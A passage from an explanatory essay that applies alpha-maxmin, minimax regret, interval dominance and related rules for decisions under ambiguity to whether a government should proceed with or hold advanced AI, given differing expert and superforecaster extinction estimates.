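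Troffaes explains that maxmin over expected utilities becomes Wald's rule when the decision-maker is completely ignorant, which here would mean a range from 0% to 100%. With any narrower range, the two rules can disagree. The objection that "maxmin would forbid every technology that could conceivably kill us all" is therefore an objection to Wald's rule, since maxmin with the base range permits AI under the 4.9% limit.

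### Putting a weight on the worst case

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that he was interested in cases where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. He also looked for conditions under which a decision-maker should consider only the best and worst outcomes, and later refined the result with Kenneth Arrow.

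Suppose there are three possible states of the world. One bet wins only in the first state, and another wins in both the second and the third. Each bet has the same result in the second state as in the third, so merging those two states shouldn't affect the comparison. After the merger, each bet wins in one state out of two. If the labels of the states don't matter either, the bets are equally good, so winning in two states out of three is no better than winning in one. An option that wins in one state, loses in another and has a middling payoff in the third falls between winning in one state and winning in two, so the middling payoff can't matter.

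This is much more persuasive for someone who knows nothing about the three states than for someone who thinks they are roughly equally likely. Even for the first person, the 2020 post shows that the conditions become contradictory if one adds that an option is strictly better than another whenever it is never worse and sometimes better.

Hurwicz's original rule does not suit AI extinction because it ignores the forecasts. It puts a weight of alpha on the worst outcome and the remaining weight on the best. Proceeding then scores (1 − alpha)/(1 − *d*), so a government following the rule should proceed only if alpha is below the break-even risk. Alpha takes the place of the extinction probability, and even a seemingly moderate alpha of 0.5 would mean treating extinction as 50% likely.

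Alpha-maxmin avoids this by applying the weight to expected utilities. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, which appeared in a journal in 2004, keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms but drop uncertainty aversion. They prove that a person then values each option somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility across her set of probabilities. A value nearer the lowest indicates more aversion to ambiguity, and her aversion may differ from option to option. It becomes the same for all options if she meets one further condition, which is to be indifferent between any two options that share the same lowest and the same highest expected utility. Her score for an option is then:

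score(*f*) = alpha × lowest EU + (1 − alpha) × highest EU

An alpha of 1 gives maxmin, which Ghirardato and colleagues show is the most ambiguity-averse way to use a given set. Experiments give some reason to allow lower values. The paper cites one in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley would pay an average of about $41 for bets on San Francisco's temperature, but only about $25 for matching bets on Istanbul's. In other experiments it cites, some people preferred the ambiguous option.

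Proceeding has its lowest expected utility at 3% and its highest at 0.38%. Its score is therefore its expected utility at a single probability:

alpha × 3% + (1 − alpha) × 0.38% = 0.38% + 2.62% × alpha

| Alpha | Probability used | Limit of 0.78% | Limit of 1.9% | Limit of 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| 0.25 | 1.04% | hold | proceed | proceed |
| 0.5 | 1.69% | hold | proceed | proceed |
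| 0.75 | 2.35% | hold | hold | proceed |
| 1 (maxmin) | 3% | hold | hold | proceed |

The verdict changes when this probability equals the limit, which happens at an alpha of (limit − 0.38%)/2.62%. That is 0.15 for the 0.78% limit and 0.58 for the 1.9% limit. For the 4.9% limit it would be about 1.7, but alpha can't exceed 1, so the verdict never changes.

### Why the flip points match those for pooling

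Under alpha-maxmin, the verdict flips at values of alpha equal to the expert weights at which it flipped under expected utility, because the two rules rank options identically in problems like this one.

*Claim.* If no option gets better as the probability of extinction rises, alpha-maxmin ranks the options exactly as expected utility does with a weight of alpha on the experts' estimate.

*Proof.* Let *S* be an option's value if humanity survives and *X* its value if extinction occurs. The option's expected utility at probability *p* is

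(1 − *p*)*S* + *pX* = *S* − (*S* − *X*)*p*

which is a straight line in *p*. By assumption the line never rises, so its lowest value is at 3% and its highest is at 0.38%. The alpha-maxmin score is therefore

alpha × [*S* − (*S* − *X*) × 3%] + (1 − alpha) × [*S* − (*S* − *X*) × 0.38%]

which simplifies to

*S* − (*S* − *X*) × [alpha × 3% + (1 − alpha) × 0.38%]

This is the option's expected utility at the pooled probability in the last bracket. The pooled probability is the same for every option, so the two rules rank the options identically.

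Holding meets the assumption because its line is flat. A slower rollout or a licensing scheme would also meet it, as long as success under that policy is worth at least as much as extinction. It is hard to think of an AI policy that would fail this condition.

The result also holds with more than two outcomes, whenever one set of forecasts is the worst for every option and another is the best for every option. In a related result, Ghirardato and colleagues prove that if ranking all the probabilities by expected utility gives the same order for two options, then one option's expected utility is a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. Such options depend on the ambiguity in the same way, so an ambiguity-averse person has no reason to treat them differently.

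### Do the two rules differ only in their justification?

For a single choice between proceeding and holding, with a fixed range, alpha-maxmin and a weighted average of the two estimates can lead to the same decision. If one minister has an alpha of 0.7 and another gives the experts 70% of the weight, both hold under the 1.9% limit, and an observer could not tell from their decisions which rule each used. The first would say she is cautious about ambiguity, while the second would say the experts are more likely to be right.

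Alpha-maxmin and expected utility can differ on options that pay off in a disaster. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit from preparation, but survivors of a smaller catastrophe might. The tournament's median probabilities of AI killing more than 10% of humans were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Suppose a government with an alpha of 0.7 separately judges an AI project and a food stockpile that would be useful only after such a catastrophe. The project does worst if the probability is 12%, so the government uses 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 2.13%, or 9.0%. The stockpile does worst if the probability is 2.13%, because the money is then more likely to be wasted, so the government uses 0.7 × 2.13% + 0.3 × 12%, or 5.1%. Under expected utility with 70% of the weight on the experts, it would use 9.0% for both decisions, since they depend on the same event.

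A defender of alpha-maxmin can reply that the government should judge the project and the stockpile as a package, since one hedges the other. The government would use 9.0% for both, as long as the package still does worse when catastrophe is more likely. That is a fair answer for a small cabinet, but different departments often make these decisions in different years.

The rules also respond differently to evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose a minister gives the groups equal weight, and AI then reaches another benchmark result to which experts had given a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%, their averages for the four earlier benchmarks. If she treats the groups as rival theories, Bayes's rule raises the experts' weight from 50% to 72%. The pooled risk rises from 1.69% to 2.26%, which changes the verdict under the 1.9% limit from proceed to hold. If she used alpha-maxmin with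 an alpha of 0.5 instead, she would have no reason to become more averse to ambiguity after the same result, so she would still use 1.69% unless the groups revised their estimates. This may be an advantage, because short-run accuracy has so far had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. But if better evidence on accuracy arrived, she would need another way to take it into account.

Equal weighting and alpha-maxmin also differ in whether the result depends on how an analyst groups the forecasters. Denœux describes an investor who picks the stock with the best average payoff across three economic scenarios. If the investor splits one scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars", the average changes and a different stock comes out best. Equal weighting of forecasters has the same weakness. If an analyst splits the AI experts into two panels that each say 3%, and gives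 each panel the same weight as the superforecasters, the average rises from 1.69% to 2.13%. That is above the 1.9% limit, so the government would hold. The split doesn't change the result under alpha-maxmin.

The drawback is that real information inside the range makes no difference either. If a third group, as credible as the other two, estimated the risk at 1%, the equal-weight average would fall to 1.46%, but a government using alpha-maxmin would make the same decision as before.

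### What alpha means

An expert weight of 58% has a fairly clear meaning, but few people know whether their alpha is above 0.58. A bet can help them find out. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran experiments to find what known chance of drawing a red ball makes people indifferent between betting on red and taking an ambiguous bet. With Ellsberg's ninety marbles, the chance of drawing blue is anywhere from zero to two in three. A person using alpha-maxmin values a bet on blue the same as a bet with a known (1 − alpha) × 2/3 chance of winning.

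If her alpha is 0.58, the bet on blue is worth the same to her as a known 28% chance of the same prize. If she would swap the bet for a known chance below 28%, she should hold under the 1.9% limit. Under the 0.78% limit, the corresponding figure is 57%, so she should hold unless she is strikingly optimistic about ambiguous bets. Anyone with Ellsberg's usual preference for red, which has a known chance of one in three, must have an alpha above 0.5. These preferences may not be the right guide to extinction policy, because a minister might reasonably think she should be more careful with other people's lives than with her own small bets.

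Even a careful experiment can't measure alpha without assuming a range. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, analyses why the same preferences can fit several combinations of alpha and a set of probabilities. For example, someone with an alpha of 0.7 and the base range of 0.38% to 3% uses 2.21% for options that get worse as extinction becomes likelier and 1.17% for options that get better. Someone who follows pure maxmin with a range of 1.17% to 2.21% uses the same two probabilities. They would agree about every bet on whether extinction occurs, even though the first looks moderately cautious and very uncertain, and the second looks extremely cautious and less uncertain.

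Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) found in *The α-MEU model* that, when there are finitely many states of the world, an alpha-maxmin decision-maker satisfies the axioms of Ghirardato and colleagues only if alpha is 0 or 1. Those axioms therefore can't justify an alpha of 0.7 in a model whose only states are extinction and survival. A government can still use the formula as a policy rule, but its alpha is meaningful only if the range of probabilities comes from an outside source, such as the tournament.

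### When one extreme estimate decides

Under maxmin, AI passes only the 4.9% limit, and that result is easy to overturn. If the range had to include every prominent individual's estimate, Yampolskiy's 99% would become the upper end and the government would hold under all three limits. Alpha-maxmin offers only limited protection against such high estimates. The verdict under the 4.9% limit changes to hold at an alpha of 0.05 if the upper end is 99%, and at 0.23 if it is 20%, the top of Hinton's range.

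Under maxmin, it also makes no difference how plausible the upper end is. Suppose a minister is 99% sure that the superforecasters are right and 1% sure that the experts are. Under expected utility, she would use a probability of 0.41% and proceed under every test limit. If she uses maxmin and keeps the experts' estimate in her range, she has to judge AI at 3%, just as she would if she were almost certain the experts were right.

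The rule can even make information unwelcome. In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs or an aversion to information. Gilboa and Schmeidler's urn example shows how the aversion to information arises. Someone draws one ball from each urn and keeps the balls hidden, and a person holds a bet that pays $100 if the ball from urn A is black. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth $50 to her.

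Now someone offers to tell her whether the two balls match. The chance that the ball from urn A is black would then equal the share of black balls in urn B if they match, or the share of red balls if they don't, and either share could be anything from zero to one. If she updates each probability in her set separately, the bet is worth nothing to her after either answer, so beforehand she would pay almost $50 not to be told.

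A government could face the same problem. Under the 4.9% limit it would proceed at 3%, but experts might disagree so much about what a safety test means that either result would push the top of the range above 4.9%. The government would then hold whatever the test found, so if it wanted to proceed, it would have a reason to cancel the test. Troffaes notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has also argued against maxmin for decisions made in several steps. This is a serious objection for AI policy, which will involve many steps. A government could avoid the problem by committing to a plan before the test, but it would have to follow that plan even when maxmin later recommended something else.

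Nehring answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein by separating the idea of ambiguity from particular models of ambiguity aversion. Evidence can be too thin to support a single probability, which justifies using a range of probabilities even if maxmin is a poor rule for making decisions with that range.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a more modest defence of maxmin. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding meets both standards. Under the 1.9% limit, neither choice is objectively rational, but holding is subjectively rational. A minister who holds on that basis can defend her decision without claiming that everyone who accepts the range must agree.

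The most practical reply is to control which estimates enter the range. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose something similar in statistics, working with a refined set of probabilities because a very large set may contain unrealistic ones. For AI, a government could require that each end of the range be the median of a group of a minimum size, that everyone answer the same question, and that officials fix these conditions before seeing the result. The base range largely meets this standard. Its upper end is the median of 29 experts' estimates, so one expert could change an answer from 5% to 99% without moving the median.

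Officials then consider plausibility when they build the range instead of when they apply the rule. This answers the complaint about lone extreme estimates, but the range has a sharp boundary, so a slight change in an estimate can determine whether it decides the verdict or is ignored. If the government used the AI experts' quartiles as the ends of its range instead of the two medians, the upper end would be 12%, and the government would hold even under the 4.9% limit. Anyone who uses maxmin to justify proceeding under that limit therefore has to explain why the range should leave out the quarter of experts who gave 12% or more.

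## Minimax regret: comparing the costs of being wrong

Under the 1.9% limit, a government using maxmin holds without asking what it would give up if the superforecasters were right. Minimax regret counts that cost too, because it chooses the option whose largest regret across the range is smallest. Regret is an option's shortfall from the best one at a given probability:

regret(*f*, *p*) = highest EU at *p* among all the options − EU(*f*, *p*)

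Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone feeling regret. This suits AI, because a government that held off would never learn whether AI would have gone well, and one that proceeded and survived still wouldn't know whether the risk had been 0.38% or 3%. Bonanno, in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, adapts the rule to decision-makers who may never discover which state of the world they were in.

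### The midpoint of the range

With the payoff model used for the other rules, the 1.9% limit gives these figures. Regrets are percentages of the value of holding.

| Option | Value at 0.38% | Value at 3% | Regret at 0.38% | Regret at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1.0155 | 0.9888 | 0 | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 1.55% | 0 | 1.55% |

Proceeding when the experts are right costs 1.12%, and holding when the superforecasters are right costs 1.55%. The government should therefore proceed.

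The same comparison works for any break-even risk *d* between 0.38% and 3%. Proceeding has its largest regret, (3% − *d*)/(1 − *d*), if the risk is 3%. Holding has its largest regret, (*d* − 0.38%)/(1 − *d*), if the risk is 0.38%. The denominators are equal, so proceeding has the smaller maximum regret when 3% − *d* is less than *d* − 0.38%. Minimax regret therefore favors proceeding when *d* is above 1.69%, the midpoint of the range, and holding when *d* is below it.

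| Limit | Largest regret of proceeding | Largest regret of holding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 2.24% | 0.40% | hold |
| 1.9% | 1.12% | 1.55% | proceed |
| 4.9% | 0 | 4.75% | proceed |

Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding is the better option at every probability in the range, so it has no regret at all.

These verdicts match those from pooling the two medians equally, but the government doesn't have to believe that the two groups are equally likely to be right. Instead, it has to trust the ends of the range. Under the 1.9% limit, for example, the verdict would change to "hold" if the experts' median were above 3.42% instead of 3%. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities this way often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

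### Regret over outcomes

When the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, he compared outcomes and used no probabilities. For AI there are two possible states of the world: one in which it would succeed and one in which it would cause extinction. With a break-even risk of 1.9%, the regrets are:

| Option | AI would succeed | AI would cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1 |
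| Hold | 0.0194 | 0 |

If proceeding leads to extinction, its regret is 1, because the government ends up with 0 when it could have held and kept 1. If AI would have succeeded, holding has a regret of *d*/(1 − *d*), the gain the government missed. That exceeds 1 only if *d* is above 50%, so the government should hold under all three test limits. The forecasts don't affect this result, which is the same as for a range from 0% to 100%, whose midpoint is 50%.

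Savage's rule is still less strict than Wald's, which forbids proceeding at any extinction probability above zero. One of Jones's planners, with near-log utility and the prospect of a singularity, had a break-even risk of 93.4% and would proceed under Savage's rule. Regret also excludes any loss that the decision can't affect. If an asteroid would kill everyone whatever the government does, neither option has any regret.

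*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) uses a version of minimax regret that allows for a range of probabilities. It calculates the regret in each state, as Savage did, averages it using each probability in the range, and judges each option by its largest average. Proceeding has a regret of 1 if extinction occurs, which averages 3% at the top of the range. Holding has a regret of 1.94% if AI would succeed, which averages 1.93% at the bottom. Because holding has the smaller maximum, a government using this version should hold under the 1.9% limit.

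| What regret is taken over | Proceed, at 1.9% | Hold, at 1.9% | Proceed if the break-even risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values at each probability | 1.12% | 1.55% | 1.69% |
| Outcomes, averaged at each probability (Halpern and Leung) | 3% | 1.93% | 2.92% |
| Outcomes alone (Savage) | 100% | 1.94% | 50% |

Halpern and Leung's figures are higher than those in the top row because they compare the government with someone who knows how AI will turn out. That person would outdo the best choice made without that knowledge by 1.88% of the value of holding when the risk is 3%, and by 0.38% when the risk is 0.38%. Adding 1.88% to the 1.12% for proceeding gives 3%, and adding 0.38% to the 1.55% for holding gives 1.93%. With a single probability, the extra amount would be the same for both options and couldn't affect the choice.

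If the dispute is about which group's estimate to use, the expected values in the top row are the better basis. No government can know beforehand how AI will turn out, so it makes little sense to judge a decision against one made with that knowledge. But someone who thinks research could soon settle whether advanced AI is lethal has a reason to prefer Halpern and Leung's version, since the government could then obtain that knowledge before deciding. An analyst who reports a minimax regret result should specify the version, because under the 1.9% limit the answer depends on it.

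### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose officials add a third option under the 1.9% limit, perhaps an expensive inspection scheme whose benefits cover its costs only if AI is as dangerous as the experts think. The scheme is worth 1.005 if the risk is 3% and 0.995 if it is 0.38%.

| Option | Regret at 0.38% | Regret at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1.62% | 1.62% |
| Hold | 1.55% | 0.50% | 1.55% |
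| Inspection scheme | 2.05% | 0 | 2.05% |

The scheme ranks last under minimax regret, but adding it as an option changes the choice from proceeding to holding. It raises the best available value at 3% from 1 to 1.005, which increases the regret of proceeding there. Holding's largest regret is at 0.38%, where the scheme doesn't change the best available value, so that regret stays the same.

Few AI policies become more valuable as the danger grows, so that example is a little artificial. Adding a more realistic option can push a government towards proceeding. Under the 0.78% limit, the government should hold. Suppose a company then proposes a rushed programme with three times the extinction risk but a larger reward, so that success is worth 1.04 instead of 1.008. The rushed programme would be worth 1.028 if the superforecasters are right and 0.946 if the experts are. The largest regrets become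 2.41% for proceeding normally, 2.81% for holding and 5.36% for rushing. The government should now reject the rushed programme but proceed with the ordinary one, which it would have turned down without the company's proposal.

Halpern and Leung give a similar example with a robot that has dropped the cupcakes it was delivering and must choose whether to carry on, turn back or stop to check the damage. Checking has the smallest regret. If the robot could also take a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, then carrying on would have the smallest regret.

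These cases violate a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who in 1954 considered the violation a very serious objection to minimax regret. Chernoff thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can make it the minimax-regret choice. Under the 0.78% and 1.9% limits, holding is best at 3% and proceeding is best at 0.38%, so whoever writes the list of options could in principle obtain either result. Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding beats holding throughout the range, so no added option can make holding the minimax-regret choice.

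Their concern is practical because firms competing for public projects could exploit the rule, which Britain's National Grid has used in an annual review of which network upgrades to start. They also prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies the independence principle amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. A government that wants to use regrets in this way and satisfy the principle must therefore choose how much weight to give each group.

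Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must satisfy the principle or showed that violating it leads to worse results. A farmer choosing between corn, soy and leaving a field fallow wants to do well with those three options, and has no practical interest in whether the choice would be consistent with one from a different list. This answers Chernoff well but Anderson and Zachary less well, because the farmer's options depend on soil and climate, whereas a government's options often come from people who want a particular decision.

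Defenders can also point out that adding an option can't change the choice among the others if some existing option is at least as good as the new one at every probability. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which people prefer a product because a seller offers a plainly inferior version beside it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds the same condition into a version of the rule for decisions that respond to new data. This protection doesn't cover the company's rush, however, because rushing is the best option if the superforecasters are right.

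A government could make manipulation harder by measuring regret against every feasible option instead of only those submitted. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, comparing each candidate with the best possible policy under each of 100 model structures. The government could also start by excluding any option that breaks its limit on every estimate. That would remove the rush, which carries a 1.14% risk of extinction even on the superforecasters' estimate, and the choice under the 0.78% limit would again be to hold.

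### Two kinds of mistake

Manski favours minimax regret largely because it treats wrongly adopting a policy the same as wrongly rejecting it. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) criticises policymakers for usually putting the burden of proof on whatever is new. For example, he says medical researchers testing a treatment conventionally fix the chance of wrongly adopting a useless one at 5% but accept a 10% to 20% chance of missing a good one, without considering how much harm each mistake would do. Regret takes account of both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do.

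Maxmin makes it even harder to justify an innovation. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, calls it ultra-conservative because a planner using it rejects an innovation that would be worse than a well-understood status quo in even one state considered possible. Here the status quo is holding, so under the 1.9% limit, a government using maxmin would hold even if the potential gain were far larger than the potential loss.

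Anderson and Zachary offer some evidence that minimax regret leads to lower average costs than minimizing the worst-case cost. In simulated problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret had an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the other rule. The difference is only about 4%, and random costs are a poor model of a choice in which one outcome is extinction.

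There is also good reason to treat the two mistakes differently for AI, because a government that wrongly holds can proceed later, while one that wrongly proceeds may be unable to reverse its decision. The regret of 1.55% assumes that holding gives up the benefits forever. If the superforecasters are right and the government could still recover more than about 28% of that gain by proceeding later, the largest regret of holding would fall below 1.12%. The rule would then favor holding for now under the 1.9% limit.

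### Dividing the choice

A planner doesn't always have to treat everyone the same way. Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between a familiar treatment and a new one, and can't tell which is better, minimax regret always gives some people each. If welfare is proportional to the average outcome, the share who should receive the new treatment is:

(best value of the new − value of the old)/(best value of the new − worst value of the new)

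Under the 1.9% limit, with proceeding as the new treatment, this gives 0.0155/0.0267, or 58%. The mixture's regret is 58% of the 1.12% loss if the experts are right, and 42% of the 1.55% gain if the superforecasters are right. Both come to 0.65%, well below the largest regret of either option alone. The share assigned to proceeding would be 15% under the 0.78% limit and 100% under the 4.9% limit.

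Manski illustrates the idea with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who doesn't get the right treatment. There are two treatments, and only one works. In the 2005 version, doctors agree that one treatment has a 70% chance of working. Giving it to everyone would save the most lives on average, but it would leave a 30% chance of human extinction. Dividing people between the treatments guarantees that some survive. For a planner who values survival by the logarithm of the share of people who live, the best division gives 70% of people the treatment doctors favor and 30% the other.

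This works because one patient's treatment doesn't affect whether another patient lives. But AI that caused extinction would also kill people in countries that had banned it. Manski sees the same obstacle in climate policy, where governments could set different rules for different emitters but couldn't confine the effects, since "we inhabit one Earth".

If some countries proceed while others hold, the result could be worse than if all proceed or all hold. Suppose that countries accounting for 58% of AI's potential benefits proceed and the rest hold, giving up the other 42%, but the extinction risk is as high as if everyone had proceeded. The largest regret is then 1.91%, compared with 1.12% for proceeding everywhere and 1.55% for holding everywhere.

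It would also be unfair to the countries that held, which would bear the risk without their share of the benefits. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers the objection that dividing patients violates equal treatment. For x-pox, a random draw partly answers this objection because it can give every patient the same chance of each treatment. But holding gives a country's people no similar chance of escaping an AI catastrophe.

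A government could instead run a lottery with a 58% chance of proceeding. Manski distinguishes this random choice from a fractional one, in which fixed shares of the population receive each treatment. If the government averages regret over the lottery's two outcomes before the draw, its largest regret is again 0.65%. But after the draw, it has either proceeded or held for everyone, and the lottery hasn't made people's survival any more independent of one another's.

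A 58% share would make sense for a limited rollout that reduced the benefits and the danger by the same proportion. That might be possible if the danger grew steadily with the number of AI systems in use. If a single system could cause extinction, most of the danger might come with the first one.

Manski also argues that dividing people produces evidence. In one example, a school district starts by putting 32.5% of pupils in a new programme, raises the share as results come in, and enrols everyone by the fifth cohort. A limited release of AI could likewise reveal ordinary failures, but it would reveal little about extinction directly, because both groups expect survival. Even if AI had not caused extinction by 2100, that result would barely favour either group's estimate, since the superforecasters gave it a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%.

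### Giving some estimates less influence

Ordinary minimax regret gives a barely credible probability as much influence as a well-supported one. Halpern and Leung give each probability a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. They multiply each regret by the weight of the probability at which it occurs, then choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so splitting the experts into two panels with the same estimate doesn't change the choice.

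Taking the two medians as the only candidates, and regret over expected values, the verdicts change at these weights:

- Under the 0.78% limit, the government should hold unless the experts' weight is below 0.18.
- Under the 1.9% limit, it should proceed unless the superforecasters' weight is below 0.72.
- Under the 4.9% limit, it should proceed whatever the weights, provided the superforecasters' estimate has some weight or the experts' does.

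Halpern and Leung set the weights by how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. In their example, a robot thinks its fall broke either one or ten of 1,000 cupcakes, and a passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact. The chance of those 100 being intact was 90% if one cupcake broke and about 35% if ten did, so the weight on ten drops to about 0.39. If the robot updated each hypothesis separately, without weights, it would still treat the two equally after hearing that 990 cupcakes were intact.

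The same method would make the government's decision depend on the groups' forecasting records. If both groups start with a weight of 1 and AI then achieves a result that experts had given a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%, the superforecasters' weight also drops to 0.39. The largest weighted regret of holding falls to 0.61%, so the government should hold under the 1.9% limit. But Halpern and Leung consider this kind of updating appropriate only when a stable process generates the observations, and progress on benchmarks is a different matter from the chance of extinction.

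Weights can also limit the influence of extreme estimates. If the range included Yampolskiy's 99%, its midpoint would be 49.7%, and a government using ordinary minimax regret would hold under all three limits. With a weight of 0.01 on that estimate and 1 on both medians, the government should still proceed under the 1.9% limit, but if the 0.01 were raised to 0.02, it should hold. Few people could say confidently which weight the estimate deserves.

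## Interval dominance: ruling out options and adding a safeguarded one

Minimax regret always ends in a choice, but interval dominance can leave the question open. It discards option *f* only if there is another option *g* for which:

highest EU of *f* < lowest EU of *g*

Every other option stays on the list.

For this rule, Troffaes refers readers to Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini's *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003), which describes a program that diagnoses dementia from patients' scores on cognitive tests. Because much of the data was missing, the program uses sets of probabilities, and it can give more than one diagnosis when the scores don't separate them. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, trace the idea behind the rule to Peter Fishburn's mathematical work in the early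 1970s and to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who proposed it in 1983.

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, give a quick way to apply the rule. One finds the option maxmin would choose, then discards every option whose best value is below the maxmin choice's worst value, so the maxmin choice itself is never discarded.

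### Proceed or hold

Holding is worth 1 at every probability, so the government only has to check whether proceeding is always worth more than 1, always less, or neither. It discards holding if the upper end of the range is below the limit, and proceeding if the lower end is above it. Otherwise it keeps both.

Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding is worth at least 1.0200, so the government discards holding and proceeds. Proceeding is worth between 0.9888 and 1.0155 under the 1.9% limit, and between 0.9776 and 1.0040 under the 0.78% limit. Both intervals contain 1, so the government discards neither option. None of the test limits is strict enough to discard proceeding, but HSE's lower boundary, which converts to 0.0078%, would be strict enough.

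Interval dominance leaves the choice undecided under the 0.78% limit because it does not compare the size of the possible gain with the size of the possible loss. Proceeding could gain 0.4% of the value of holding or lose 2.2%.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Two related rules usually leave a shorter list of options. Under **maximality**, the government discards an option if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Under **E-admissibility**, it keeps an option only if that option is best, or tied for best, at one or more probabilities in the range.

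Each decision rule leaves a different set of the six coin bets in Troffaes's paper. One bet pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails, while another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The first is better than the second only if the chance of heads is above 75%, and this coin's chance is at most 70%, so a player using maximality discards the first. A player using interval dominance keeps it, because its expected value could be as high as 2.78 and a third, safe bet guarantees only 2.35.

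The safe bet survives maximality because no other bet beats it throughout the range. It fails E-admissibility because it is not the best bet at any probability. Troffaes also argues against the safe bet by pointing out that a player could choose at random between two of the others. Choosing the bet that pays 4 on tails 20% of the time, and the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails 80% of the time, gives an average of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands.

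A compromise on AI could fail in the same way. Suppose that, under the 1.9% limit, officials propose a limited rollout worth 1.005 if the superforecasters are right and 0.993 if the experts are. The rollout is better than holding if the superforecasters are right and better than proceeding if the experts are, so a government using maximality would keep it. But at every probability in the range, either proceeding or holding is better than the rollout, so a government using E-admissibility would drop it. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) examines what a decision-maker can miss by comparing options only two at a time, as maximality does.

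When the only options are proceeding and holding, all three rules give the same result. Interval dominance compares the worst value of proceeding with the best value of holding, while maximality compares the two options at each probability. Since holding is always worth 1, both rules discard holding exactly when the worst value of proceeding is above 1, and discard proceeding exactly when its best value is below 1. If neither option is better throughout the probability range, each is best somewhere in it, so E-admissibility also keeps both.

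### Adding a safeguard

The rules stop agreeing once the government has a third option. Suppose it could proceed with a safeguard that halves the probability of extinction, *p*, and costs 0.1% of the value of success. With a break-even risk of *d*, this option is worth:

0.999 × (1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *d*)

| Limit | Proceed without safeguard | Proceed with safeguard | Kept under interval dominance | Kept under maximality and E-admissibility |
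|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 0.9776 to 1.0040 | 0.9918 to 1.0049 | all three options | hold, safeguarded |
| 1.9% | 0.9888 to 1.0155 | 1.0031 to 1.0164 | both ways of proceeding | safeguarded |
| 4.9% | 1.0200 to 1.0475 | 1.0347 to 1.0485 | both ways of proceeding | safeguarded |

Under the 4.9% limit, proceeding with the safeguard is worth 1.0485 if the superforecasters are right and 1.0347 if the experts are. Proceeding without it is worth 1.0475 and 1.0200, respectively. The safeguarded option is also better at every probability in between, so nobody who accepts the range has a reason to proceed without the safeguard. But interval dominance rules out neither option, because their intervals overlap.

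The result is worse under the 1.9% limit. The safeguarded option is always worth more than 1, so the government discards holding. It keeps the option of proceeding without the safeguard, even though that is worth only 0.9888 on the experts' estimate, less than holding. An official who assumed that every remaining option was permitted could approve the most dangerous one.

Denœux explains that this happens because interval dominance allows a different probability for each option. The rule compares proceeding without the safeguard at a risk of 0.38% to proceeding with it when the underlying risk is 3%, although only one of those figures can be right. Echenique and colleagues describe the rule as suited to someone who knows roughly how well each option might turn out but can't work out how the results depend on the same unknown facts. They prove that anyone who follows the rule and always prefers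 an option that is better in every state must be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

Comparing the options separately would make sense if their risks were unrelated. If the safeguarded system used an entirely different design, the superforecasters could be right about the ordinary design while the experts were right about the safer one. Proceeding without the safeguard would then be better in at least one possible case, so maximality would keep that option too. But if the safeguard is added to the same system, the risks are related, because whatever makes that system dangerous affects both versions.

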